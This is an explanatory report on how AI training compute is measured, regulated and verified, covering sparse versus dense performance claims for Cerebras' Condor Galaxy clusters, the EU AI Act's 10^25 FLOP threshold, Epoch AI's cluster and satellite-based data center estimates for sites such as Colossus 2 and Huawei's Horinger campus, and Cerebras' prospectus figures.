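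In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It specified that the threshold of 10^20 operations per second was "without sparsity" and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Excluding sparsity removed one of two sources of ambiguity, but counts could still differ by a factor of two depending on whether the operations used 16 or 8 bits, and newer chips with 4-bit circuits would have widened that difference. The department could have adjusted for this by multiplying operations per second by their bit length, as its export rules do.

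President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the proposed rule was final. The revocation ended the federal duty to report clusters.

Condor Galaxy would have fallen below the threshold in any case. Its nine clusters were planned for nine sites and had a combined 36 advertised exaflops, about a third of the threshold. The 2,048-system machine that Cerebras described in 2024 exceeds the threshold only by its advertised figure of 256 exaflops, which is two and a half times the threshold. Its dense peak of about 31 exaFLOP/s is less than a third of the threshold.

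### The European threshold for models

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold to the model, not to the machine that trained it. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as having "high-impact capabilities", and so as posing a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

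The Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment on floating-point numbers. The definition does not depend on precision, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 64-bit one. A developer that moves from 16 to 8 bits can therefore reach the threshold in half the time on the same chips. Multiplications that a chip skips because of sparsity clearly do not count, since the total includes only operations used in training.

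A developer, regulator or journalist who estimates the total from the hardware can easily miss this. Take a 90-day run on CG-3 at 40% utilisation. With the 8 exaflops that Cerebras advertises:

(8 × 10^18) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

With 0.96 exaFLOP/s, the dense estimate that follows from doubling the WSE-2's published peak:

(0.96 × 10^18) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The first result is two and a half times the European threshold, and the second is less than a third of it. A developer using CG-3 would have to notify the Commission after 36 days of training based on the advertised figure, or after 301 days based on the dense figure.

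No plausible correction makes the first number right. Even at 100% utilisation, which nobody achieves, the dense figure gives only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, or 8.6 × 10^24 if the estimate of the WSE-3's peak is 15% too low. Training a model with seven out of eight weights at zero would not change this. CG-3 might finish that run sooner, but it would not perform more operations per second than its dense peak allows. The Commission's guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, whereas mistaking Cerebras' sparse figure for a dense one produces an error of more than 700%.

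Developers have had to comply with the European rules since August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the obligations since August 2, 2026. It can also change the threshold as hardware and training methods improve.

The Act doesn't require anyone to report the size of a cluster. Developers must document the compute and time they used for training and give this to the Commission's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. Under a separate EU energy law, operators of data centers above 500 kilowatts report their installed power and electricity use, but officials publish only totals. The United States no longer requires companies to report their clusters either, so the public record of individual clusters consists mainly of company announcements and databases that outsiders compile.

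## 2025 to 2026: how outsiders estimate the size of a cluster

Researchers have built two public databases to make up for the lack of official reporting. In April 2025 Konstantin Pilz of Georgetown University and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, published a dataset of AI supercomputers. They drew mainly on announcements and estimated power from the number of chips. In November 2025 Epoch AI started a second database from satellite images and building permits, in which it usually estimates the number of chips from the power. Both methods give useful estimates for very large sites but are little help with a cluster as small as Condor Galaxy.

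### The dataset of April 2025

Pilz and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", repeating the search for every 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract the name and chip count of any cluster on each of the more than 20,000 web pages they found. After merging duplicates, they had about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. They also took machines from the Top500, the MLPerf results and a list of GPUs for rent. The Top500 lists how many accelerator cores a machine has but often not how many chips, so they divided the core count by the number of cores per chip. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in China.

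To qualify, a cluster had to be on one campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when the cluster started up. The researchers measured performance by advertised dense peak, which doesn't account for network quality or utilisation.

The full dataset had 825 entries, and the analysis used 470 of them.

| Reason for leaving entries out | Entries |
|---|---|
| Planned, but not running in March 2025 | 113 |
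| Too small or otherwise outside the definition | 99 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 |
| Possibly spread over several sites | 36 |
| Existence or details too uncertain | 15 |

The dataset's main weakness is its coverage, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The share varies widely by owner. They found clusters with about 43% of Meta's computing power, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. They also found between 20% and 37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Nvidia sells to many customers and likes to publicise their projects, whereas Google uses its chips itself and gains little from describing each site. Because coverage is so uneven, Pilz and colleagues don't compare companies. Even among the 25 largest known training runs, they could match only about half to a cluster in the dataset, and they had official confirmation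 for a third.

The entries are also less exact than they look. Amazon described one type of cluster as having "more than 4,000" A100s, and the cloud company Vultr advertised "thousands" of AMD chips, so the researchers had to choose a number. They usually used the date of the first report about a machine as its start date. They expect this to be a few weeks or months late, but it can also be too early, as with CG-3, which Cerebras announced months before installing it.

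Costs are the least certain figures. Where an owner had not published a price, the researchers multiplied the price of the chips by 1.64 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, then subtracted 15% for a bulk discount. They expect the result to be within a factor of three of the true cost nine times out of ten. For Frontier, one of the few machines with a published price, Epoch AI lists a calculated cost of $967 million and a reported cost of $620 million, both in 2025 dollars.

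Most outsiders can't check the Chinese entries, although Epoch AI may give some trusted researchers the full data on request. In the public version, it removes the names and links and rounds every number to one significant figure, which can change a value by a third. It does this because some Chinese web pages lost information or began to serve malware after American reports cited them.

### How the dataset's rules apply to Condor Galaxy

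Epoch AI took over the dataset and later renamed it. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* now marks the dataset as deprecated and sends readers to the satellite-based one. It also explains that a performance figure sometimes comes from the owner or a news report, and is otherwise calculated from the number of chips.

For Cerebras this choice decides whether a cluster belongs in the dataset. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the threshold at the end of 2024, about when CG-3 probably started up, was the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Divided by the H100's 8-bit peak, as in Epoch AI's other conversions, the 8 exaflops that Cerebras advertises come to:

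(8 × 10^18) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 4,040 H100-equivalents

The inferred dense peak of 0.96 exaFLOP/s, with no faster 8-bit mode, gives 485. CG-3 is therefore either four times over the threshold or less than half of it. The rules require a dense figure, so 485 is correct and CG-3 does not qualify. But Cerebras has never published the dense peak, and a researcher who trusted the announcement would have included the cluster.

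### From chips to megawatts and back

Pilz and colleagues estimated the power of most clusters with a simple formula:

**peak power = power per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × facility overhead**

The power per chip is the maximum on its datasheet. The factor of 2.03 adds ordinary processors, network switches and storage. The facility overhead is the ratio of a data center's total power to the power of its computing equipment, and it accounts mostly for cooling and losses in converting electricity. The researchers put it at 1.10 for AI data centers in 2025.

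In March 2025 the largest cluster in the dataset was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Both chips draw up to 700 watts, so:

200,000 × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 megawatts

The formula comes fairly close to published power figures where they exist. For Frontier, it gives about 45 megawatts, and the reported value is 40. Across all the clusters with reported power, the correlation between reported and calculated values is 0.97. That is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because the clusters differ in size by orders of magnitude and a formula that always gave twice the right answer would correlate just as well. Owners had reported power for only about 15% of the systems.

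Both multipliers are debatable. Epoch AI later replaced 2.03 with 1.82, the ratio of the 10.2 kilowatts of a standard H100 server to the 5.6 kilowatts of its eight GPUs. This lowers the estimate for Frontier to 40.07 megawatts, almost exactly the reported value, and the estimate for Colossus to 280 megawatts. The facility overhead of 1.10 is a yearly average, but cooling needs more power on hot days. For its newer database, Epoch AI assumes a peak overhead of 1.4 unless the owner is one of the big cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists the first 100,000 H100s as 139 megawatts of computing equipment. Doubling that and multiplying by 1.4 gives about 390 megawatts for the same 200,000 chips.

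Someone who knows the power but not the number of chips can turn the formula around:

**number of chips = peak power ÷ (power per chip × 2.03 × facility overhead)**

An H100 accounts for 0.7 × 2.03 × 1.10, or 1.56 kilowatts, so a 300-megawatt data center can power about 192,000 of them. Estimating the number of chips from power is less reliable than the reverse because it requires knowing which chip the site uses. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates for four sites. The power figures cover only computing equipment (IT power), and the H100-equivalents are at 8 bits.

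| Site | Main chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI, Memphis) | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 85 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, Indiana) | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 127 |
| Colossus 1 in September 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 139 | 100,000 | 139 |
| Horinger (Huawei, Inner Mongolia) | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 210 |

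A site with 200 megawatts of IT power would count as about 235,000 H100-equivalents if it held the chips in Colossus 2, and about 95,000 if it held those in Horinger. In the United States, the owner's purchases usually narrow down which chips a site holds, but misidentifying the chip can easily cause a larger error than misjudging the power.

### Counting fans from orbit

Epoch AI opened its second database, now called AI Data Centers, with 13 American sites. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains the reasoning: chips that use this much electricity turn it into heat, and the machinery that removes the heat is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers estimate the number of chips from a photograph.

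1. **Finding the site.** Leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other databases and Epoch AI's own earlier work. A lead may name only a county. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned images of the area for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. A modern AI data center differs from a warehouse in having cooling units around it or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation close by.

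2. **Dating the construction.** The European satellite Sentinel-2 takes free, frequent, blurry pictures, good enough to show when land is cleared and when roofs go on. For details the researchers buy commercial images in which a pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

3. **Measuring the cooling.** They identify the type of cooling unit, then count the units and the fans on each. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, gives the heat that a unit can remove from the number and width of its fans and the space it takes up.

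4. **Converting cooling to power.** Total cooling capacity lies between the IT power and the power of the whole facility, because lighting and power supplies also give off heat. The researchers divide by a cooling overhead to get IT power. They then multiply by 1.2 for a large cloud company, or 1.4 for anyone else, to get facility power.

5. **Converting power to chips.** If the owner has not named the chips, the researchers assume the ones it was buying a quarter of a year earlier. They divide the IT power by the power per chip and by allowances for the rest of the server and the network. Multiplying the number of chips by the dense 8-bit peak gives the site's performance, which they convert to H100-equivalents.

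Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the third step can work. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversions.

Outsiders can also use permits to estimate a data center's power. Backup generators run on diesel and pollute the air, so a company normally needs an air-quality permit that lists their number and capacity. The application may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Generator capacity often matches the site's full power, but at the largest AI data centers it is increasingly far below it. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI settled on an estimate of 147 megawatts per building, based on six separate indications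 that ranged from 139 to 190.

### How wrong the satellite estimates can be

Based on the specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice the model's value or half of it. TechSpot attributes this to fan speed, which a still photograph doesn't show. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another estimate for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that estimate.

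That range overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the model's largest error was higher before the adjustment. Some of the reference values were themselves estimates from chip counts. A footnote gives a more cautious figure, an 80% chance that any given estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a site listed at 500 megawatts, that means a range of about 360 to 700 megawatts.

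Mistaking one kind of machine for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI first took the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which use evaporating water, and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers caught the mistake because that figure was implausible for a building of that size, and they later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. They might have missed a smaller error of the same kind.

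The conversion to chips adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI infers the chips in a data center from its estimates of what each company owns, but it bases its estimate of xAI's chips on its analysis of xAI's data centers. To avoid circular reasoning, it uses only the ownership data that doesn't come from its data center analysis.

The database's coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025 it included 13 sites, which held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the world total. By September 2026 it included 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI put the share at 46% on December 3, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate the world total from chip sales.

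Even a perfect estimate for one of these sites may not give the size of a cluster in the sense used so far. Epoch AI groups buildings with a common owner or operator if they are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and notes that they "may or may not be networked together". Pilz and colleagues tried to exclude systems that were not a single cluster. The newer database is better evidence of how much hardware exists at a site, but weaker evidence of how much of it one training run could use.

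### Whether Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt

In January 2026 Elon Musk announced on X that Colossus 2 had started up as the first gigawatt-scale AI training cluster, and that it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts by April. Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world* reported the announcement on January 18. The next day Epoch AI wrote, in a post that 3DTested reproduces, that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, "even in winter conditions", and would probably not reach a gigawatt until May. The cooling equipment could handle about 350 megawatts.

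Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a later reconstruction. The third column below shows the IT power multiplied by 1.2 and by 1.4, because Epoch AI does not give an overhead for this site.

| Date | IT power (megawatts) | Implied facility power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2026 | 239 | 290–330 | 278,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 | 590–690 | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 | 1,140–1,320 | 1,112,000 |

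By these figures, the site had about a third of the claimed power when Musk made his announcement, and less than half of the promised 1.5 gigawatts in April. Including cooling, it passed a gigawatt between April and mid-June. The computing equipment alone was still just short of a gigawatt in June.

The strongest support for Epoch AI came from the company. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which described Colossus 2 in the prospectus for its share offering. The first cluster there had about 110,000 GB200 processors and "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". A second had 110,000 of the newer GB300 and 220 megawatts, and a further phase was to add at least 220,000 GB300s and more than 400 megawatts. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the GPU servers, and adds 14% for other computing equipment. So:

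(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 ≈ 946 megawatts

This is exactly the database's figure for June. The same calculation gives 239 for January and 490 for April. Epoch AI's published estimates for Colossus 2 are therefore the company's own numbers plus a fixed allowance. The images show when each phase was probably finished and provide a check on the total. By June, the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900. Both are slightly below 946 but well within the method's error.

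The January post is the better test of satellite estimation because Epoch AI published it without the prospectus figures. The 350 megawatts of cooling it reported from satellite images is close to the roughly 330 megawatts those figures imply for the whole facility. The announced figure was off by a factor of three in January.

Musk may have been describing the planned machine. At the prospectus's 1.9 to 2 kilowatts per chip, the servers for 550,000 chips need 1.05 to 1.1 gigawatts, which fits the claim well. However, the chips in the prospectus total only 440,000 after the third phase. Counting both Memphis sites would also fall short of the claim, since Colossus 1's 340 megawatts would bring January's IT power to 579 megawatts, or about 810 with cooling. Musk may instead have meant generating capacity, but the available count is from a later date. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects,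 counted about 59 turbines in satellite images from mid-May, with roughly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. A site that makes all its own electricity also needs spare turbines, so it can't use the full amount for computing.

Epoch AI had made a similar mistake in November 2025, when it forecast that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. That date was two to four months too early. Its images accurately showed what was on the ground in January, but a forecast also depends on the pace of construction.

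### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation in November 2026. Nobody has published a chip count for the site, so they lacked the kind of evidence that settled the case of Colossus 2.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another has no visible cooling equipment. AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye concluded from the sparse cooling that these buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, and they left out the whole zone. Four buildings in the south and west zones have roofs crowded with cooling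 towers. The model estimates their combined IT power at 286 megawatts.

Three of the four buildings showed signs of operating. In one image, water vapor hangs above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Cars were parked outside one of the buildings. The fourth building looked finished but inactive. A local government notice from September implied that it was complete but not yet in operation, and Cottier and Bye expected it to start by December.

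The 286 megawatts are the capacity of the four buildings, which Huawei may not have filled. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies a reported rack occupancy of about 76%, which reduces the total to about 216 megawatts, including 170 for the three working buildings. The occupancy rate is for the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier.

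To estimate the number of chips from power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after they count as sold. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100. They then compared the result with Huawei's total sales of about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, of which Horinger would have taken roughly one in nine. That share is plausible for one of the largest data centers in China, but half that share would be equally plausible.

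The 90% confidence interval reflects these assumptions and spans almost a factor of four, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The study's main conclusion still holds because Colossus 2 is so much larger. Horinger has 7% of its computing capacity on the central estimate, and between 3% and 13% across the interval. The estimate is far too imprecise to settle closer comparisons, such as whether Horinger is larger than Huawei's campus at Wuhu, which Cottier and Bye think may be as large or slightly larger.

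### What both methods miss

**Chips that are missing or idle.** Cooling equipment shows how many chips a building could support, but companies install it before the chips arrive. SemiAnalysis, which sells its own estimates of data center capacity, notes a lag between when a data center is ready and when its GPUs are working. Even then, a site uses only 60–80% of its power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. Moving fans show that there is heat to remove, but not what share of the chips is running.

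Press releases and photographs of roofs don't show how well a cluster's chips are connected. Pilz and colleagues counted clusters with poor networks as long as the chips were on one campus, reasoning that an owner can upgrade the network for about 10–20% of the cluster's cost. This makes sense for studying what a country or company could do with its hardware, but checking whether a particular model was trained at a particular site requires knowing what network the site had at the time.

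**Training or inference.** The same chips can train a model or answer users' questions, and the building looks the same from above either way. The user may also differ from the owner. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use it, and since May 2026 Anthropic has had an agreement to use all of Colossus 1. Cloud companies often keep such arrangements secret, so outsiders may not know who is using a site. Peak FLOP/s is also a poor measure of a site that mainly does inference. Pilz and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's peak FLOP/s but comes close to it on some inference tasks because of its fast memory.

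Epoch AI looks for the largest data centers first and warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. It also can't apply its cooling model to Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips each.

Condor Galaxy is much smaller still. CG-1's 64 systems draw at most about 1.5 megawatts, less than one percent of the IT power at Horinger. CG-1 is in the Colovore data center in Santa Clara, according to Data Center Frontier's *Cerebras and G42 Introduce First Piece of a Distributed AI Supercomputing Cloud* (2023). Other companies' machines share the building and its rooftop cooling units, so even a perfect measurement of the building would leave Cerebras' share unknown. Its clusters are best checked against specifications and company accounts.

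### What stronger verification would need

Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest clusters and the total extent of their infrastructure. This would fill most of the gaps in coverage, but to verify the reports, somebody would still need access to the hardware or to records that the owner doesn't control.

An inspector could count chips, and would not have to count many. Suppose an owner claims a certain number and a tenth of them are missing. An inspector who checks 29 positions at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one empty:

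1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95

The number of checks needed is about the same for a hundred thousand chips as for a million. If only 1% of the chips are missing, the inspector needs about 300 checks. Counting is therefore easy, but the conditions for it are hard to meet. The inspector needs a complete floor plan and a free choice of where to look, and the owner must not have time to move chips in from another building.

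If manufacturers recorded the serial number and buyer of every accelerator in a register, and owners reported each resale or move, a regulator would know the type and number of chips at each site without photographing it. That would remove the largest uncertainty about Horinger. But the people with the most to hide would not report their chips. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024, almost as many as Horinger is thought to contain.

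The owner could run a standard test, as entrants to the Top500 do, while an observer timed it. This would show what the chips do, which an inspection or a register cannot. If SpaceX wrote off Colossus 2's estimated capital cost of $35.8 billion evenly over five years, each hour would cost about $820,000. A test as long as the 1,950-second Linpack run on Microsoft's Eagle would use about $440,000 of machine time, not counting the weeks of preparation. That is very little compared with the cost of the site, so expense is a weak objection to an occasional test. It is a stronger objection for small companies, which have fewer engineers to spare.

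Continuous measurement would reveal more. An electricity meter shows whether a site is busy, and sudden swings in power when thousands of GPUs pause together suggest they are training one model. Batteries like those at Colossus 2 can easily hide these swings by smoothing the load. Logs from the chips could record how many operations each chip performs and at what precision, so a regulator could add up training compute directly. But the owner controls the software that writes the logs, so the chips would need tamper-resistant hardware for the logs to be trustworthy.

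Secrecy is harder to overcome than cost. Pilz and colleagues note that companies like to hide the number and size of their systems from rivals, and detailed logs could also expose how a company trains its models or what its customers do. Chinese owners have another reason for secrecy, because announcements of new supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American sanctions. A regulator could address some of the commercial concerns by promising to keep reports confidential, but the public would be no better informed, and an owner who fears foreign sanctions would have little reason to trust the promise.

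Securities law already compels some disclosure. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States can be held liable for false statements in its prospectus, though not for leaving out details an engineer would want. Without any inspector or register, SpaceX gave investors the chip counts and megawatt figures that outsiders had been unable to confirm.

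## 2024 to 2026: what Cerebras's listing documents and its move to inference show

Cerebras first sold shares to the public in May 2026. The audited accounts it had to publish for the sale allow a rough check on how many systems it had delivered. By then it presented itself mainly as a supplier of inference. Its largest contract, with OpenAI, specifies computing capacity in megawatts. Cerebras still advertises in exaflops, and in August 2026 it doubled its advertised figure per wafer without making a new chip.

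### What a prospectus adds to a press release

A company takes a greater legal risk when it publishes a number in a prospectus than in a press release. Under American law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a false or misleading statement of an important fact, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. An accounting firm also audits the company's yearly accounts. Cerebras (2026) issued its final prospectus on May 13, when it sold 30 million shares at $185 each and raised $5.55 billion before fees.

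The 2024 draft prospectus, in which Cerebras mentioned clusters of up to 256 exaflops, is weaker evidence. Cerebras postponed that offering after regulators asked about its dependence on revenue from the United Arab Emirates, according to Asplund in *Cerebras vs Nvidia*. Nobody bought shares based on that draft, so an error in it would have had less serious consequences for the company. Drafts can also change until the last moment. Two days before the sale, Cerebras still expected a price of $150 to $160 and warned in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The final prospectus does repeat the draft's figure for 2023 revenue, $78.7 million.

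Even a final prospectus has limits as evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, does not vouch for its truth. Cerebras disclosed material weaknesses in its internal financial controls, and the law exempts newly listed companies of its size from having an auditor assess those controls. An auditor checks whether a sale took place and which year it belongs in, but not how many operations per second the product performs. Cerebras also states that its website is not part of the prospectus, so the exaflop figures on its product pages fall outside the special liability for the offering. General laws against misleading investors still apply to those figures.

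### Who paid Cerebras

According to Asplund, Cerebras's revenue rose from $24.6 million in 2022 to $78.7 million in 2023, and G42, the company's partner in Condor Galaxy, accounted for about 83% of 2023 revenue. The prospectus has more detail on 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $290.3 million | $510.0 million |
| Hardware | $212.0 million | $358.4 million |
| Cloud and other services | $78.3 million | $151.6 million |
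| G42's share of revenue | 85% | 24% |
| MBZUAI's share of revenue | at most 15% | 62% |
| Change in customers' advance payments | +$640.3 million | −$285.9 million |
| Spending on property and equipment | $23.4 million | $382.7 million |

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and G42, both in Abu Dhabi, together supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, so the company depended on that city as much as it had the year before. G42's payments halved, from about $247 million to $122 million, which fits the slow growth of Condor Galaxy after its third cluster. Cerebras's accounts define customers as the parties it invoices, so these shares show who paid for the machines, but not necessarily who uses them.

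The last row of the table reflects the move to inference. In 2025 Cerebras spent most of the $382.7 million on systems for its own cloud service, which its accounts record as equipment rather than hardware sales. Hardware still brought in 70% of revenue that year, but Cerebras expects cloud services to make up a much larger share as it delivers capacity to OpenAI.

### Checking Condor Galaxy against revenue

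The roadmap of July 2023 promised G42 576 systems by the end of 2024. Revenue sets a rough limit on how many Cerebras can have delivered. CG-1 reportedly cost $100 million and has 64 systems, or about $1.56 million each. Revenue for 2023 and 2024 together was $369 million. So:

$369 million ÷ $1.56 million ≈ 236 systems

That covers the 192 needed for the three clusters of 64 that Cerebras announced, but it is well short of 576. The result depends heavily on the price.

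| Assumed price per system | Basis | Systems for $369 million |
|---|---|---|
| $3.13 million | $100 million for CG-1's first 32 systems | 118 |
| $2.5 million | The Next Platform's guess | 148 |
| $1.56 million | $100 million for all 64 systems | 236 |
| $0.54 million | Estimated cost of materials plus the 2024 margin | 683 |

At the $3.13 million that The Next Platform assumes for CG-1, the revenue would be too low to account for the clusters Cerebras says it built, so the average price was probably lower.

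The last row estimates the price per system from the cost of materials. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the materials for a CS-3 and its companion server at $350,000 before memory prices rose in late 2025. Cerebras's gross margin on hardware was 35% in 2024. If materials had been its only hardware cost, it would have charged about $540,000 per system, and its revenue would have been enough to account for 576 systems. But the cost of hardware in the accounts also covers assembly, shipping, repairs and staff, so the real price must have been higher. Revenue alone rules out 576 systems only if the average price was above $640,000, which is likely but not certain.

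Excluding the $78.3 million Cerebras earned from cloud and other services in 2024 lowers the estimate to 186 systems at the same $1.56 million each, slightly too few for three clusters. Some of the remaining sales also went to customers other than G42.

Cerebras normally records a hardware sale when it ships or delivers the system, or when the customer accepts it, even if the customer paid long before. Advance payments grew by $640 million in 2024, enough to buy about 410 more systems at CG-1's price, so by the end of the year customers had paid for far more than they had received. Outsiders cannot tell from the accounts whether that money was for the missing Condor Galaxy clusters or for other machines, such as those MBZUAI received in 2025.

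G42 also needed fewer machines once the CS-3 was available, because Cerebras promised that the WSE-3 would double performance "for the same price". CG-1 and CG-2 were already built from CS-2s, and another 224 CS-3s would have brought the network to the promised 36 exaflops, for a total of 352 systems. At $1.56 million each, all 352 would have cost $550 million, still more than Cerebras's entire revenue in those two years. This revenue check agrees with the company's web page, which listed only three clusters, but the web page is the stronger evidence.

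### What "more than 100 exaflops" must mean

Cerebras writes in its prospectus that it operates "at massive scale with more than 100 exaflops of deployed compute". It gives no number format there and does not mention sparsity. The company's financial accounts help to settle both points.

At the advertised 125 sparse petaflops per CS-3, 100 exaflops would take 800 systems. At a dense peak of about 15 petaflops, it would take nearly 6,700. By Xie and colleagues' estimate, the materials would cost about $280 million for 800 systems and $2.3 billion for 6,700. In 2024 and 2025, Cerebras recorded $342 million in costs for the hardware it sold and spent $406 million on property and equipment, a total of $748 million. That is easily enough for the materials for 800 systems but not for 6,700, and Cerebras is very unlikely to have made up the difference in the first months of 2026.

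The 100-exaflop figure therefore almost certainly assumes sparsity. The dense 16-bit peak is about 12 exaFLOP/s, equivalent to about 12,000 H100s. All the systems Cerebras had deployed, for customers and its own cloud, had a lower combined peak than the 16,384 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3 two years earlier.

Some other comparisons in the prospectus are easier to check. Cerebras claims 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200, the ratio of 21 petabytes a second to 8 terabytes a second. Its claim of 250 times more "on-chip memory" leaves out the separate chips that hold most of a GPU's memory.

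### The CS-4: the same wafer at twice the speed

Cerebras unveiled the CS-4 on August 18, 2026. It is a full rack with three wafers, each in a removable unit with its own power conversion and cooling. The wafer, called the WSE-3 Turbo or WSE-3T, has the same number of transistors and cores and the same amount of memory as the WSE-3, and TSMC makes it with the same process. According to *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026), Cerebras doubled the clock speed by supplying far more power and removing the extra heat.

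| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1 | 3 |
| Advertised petaflops (16-bit, sparse) | 125 | 750 |
| Dense 16-bit peak, inferred (petaFLOP/s) | about 15 | about 90 |
| Memory on the wafers | 44 gigabytes | 132 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 21 petabytes/s | 129.6 petabytes/s |
| External connections | 1.2 terabits/s | 7.2 terabits/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | 2 microseconds |
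| Power | about 23 kilowatts | 125–135 kilowatts |

The 750 petaflops are a sparse 16-bit figure, according to a footnote in the specifications that StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* reproduces. Cerebras has not published a dense figure, and outsiders again disagree over whether to divide the sparse one by eight or by ten. Xie and colleagues divided by eight for the WSE-3, which would give 31 petaflops for the faster wafer, advertised at 250. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives 25, a tenth of the advertised figure. It also cites an estimate by The Register, a technology news site, that the clock rose from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz. The 25 petaflops and the 2.8 gigahertz are inconsistent if each core performs 16 operations per clock cycle, because 900,000 cores would then reach 40 petaflops.

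The memory bandwidth offers another way to find the clock speed. If each core still reads 16 bytes and writes 8 in every tick, as in the WSE-2, then:

(43.2 × 10^15) bytes per second ÷ (900,000 cores × 24 bytes) = 2.0 × 10^9 ticks per second

900,000 cores × 16 operations × (2.0 × 10^9) ticks per second ≈ 28.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

So 30 petaFLOP/s per wafer is a reasonable estimate, and one CS-4 has the dense 16-bit peak of about 91 H100s.

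The CS-4's dense peak is about 0.69 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt, barely above the CS-3's 0.65, and Xie and colleagues also expect a slight improvement at best. But Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* (2026) advertises up to ten times more throughput per watt than the CS-3. Peak arithmetic cannot explain that gain, which probably depends on how Cerebras ran the systems, for instance on how fast each user's answer had to arrive. The power figures are also estimates. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) puts each wafer at about 54 kilowatts, which would bring a rack above 160 kilowatts.

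### "56× more compute" than Nvidia's B300

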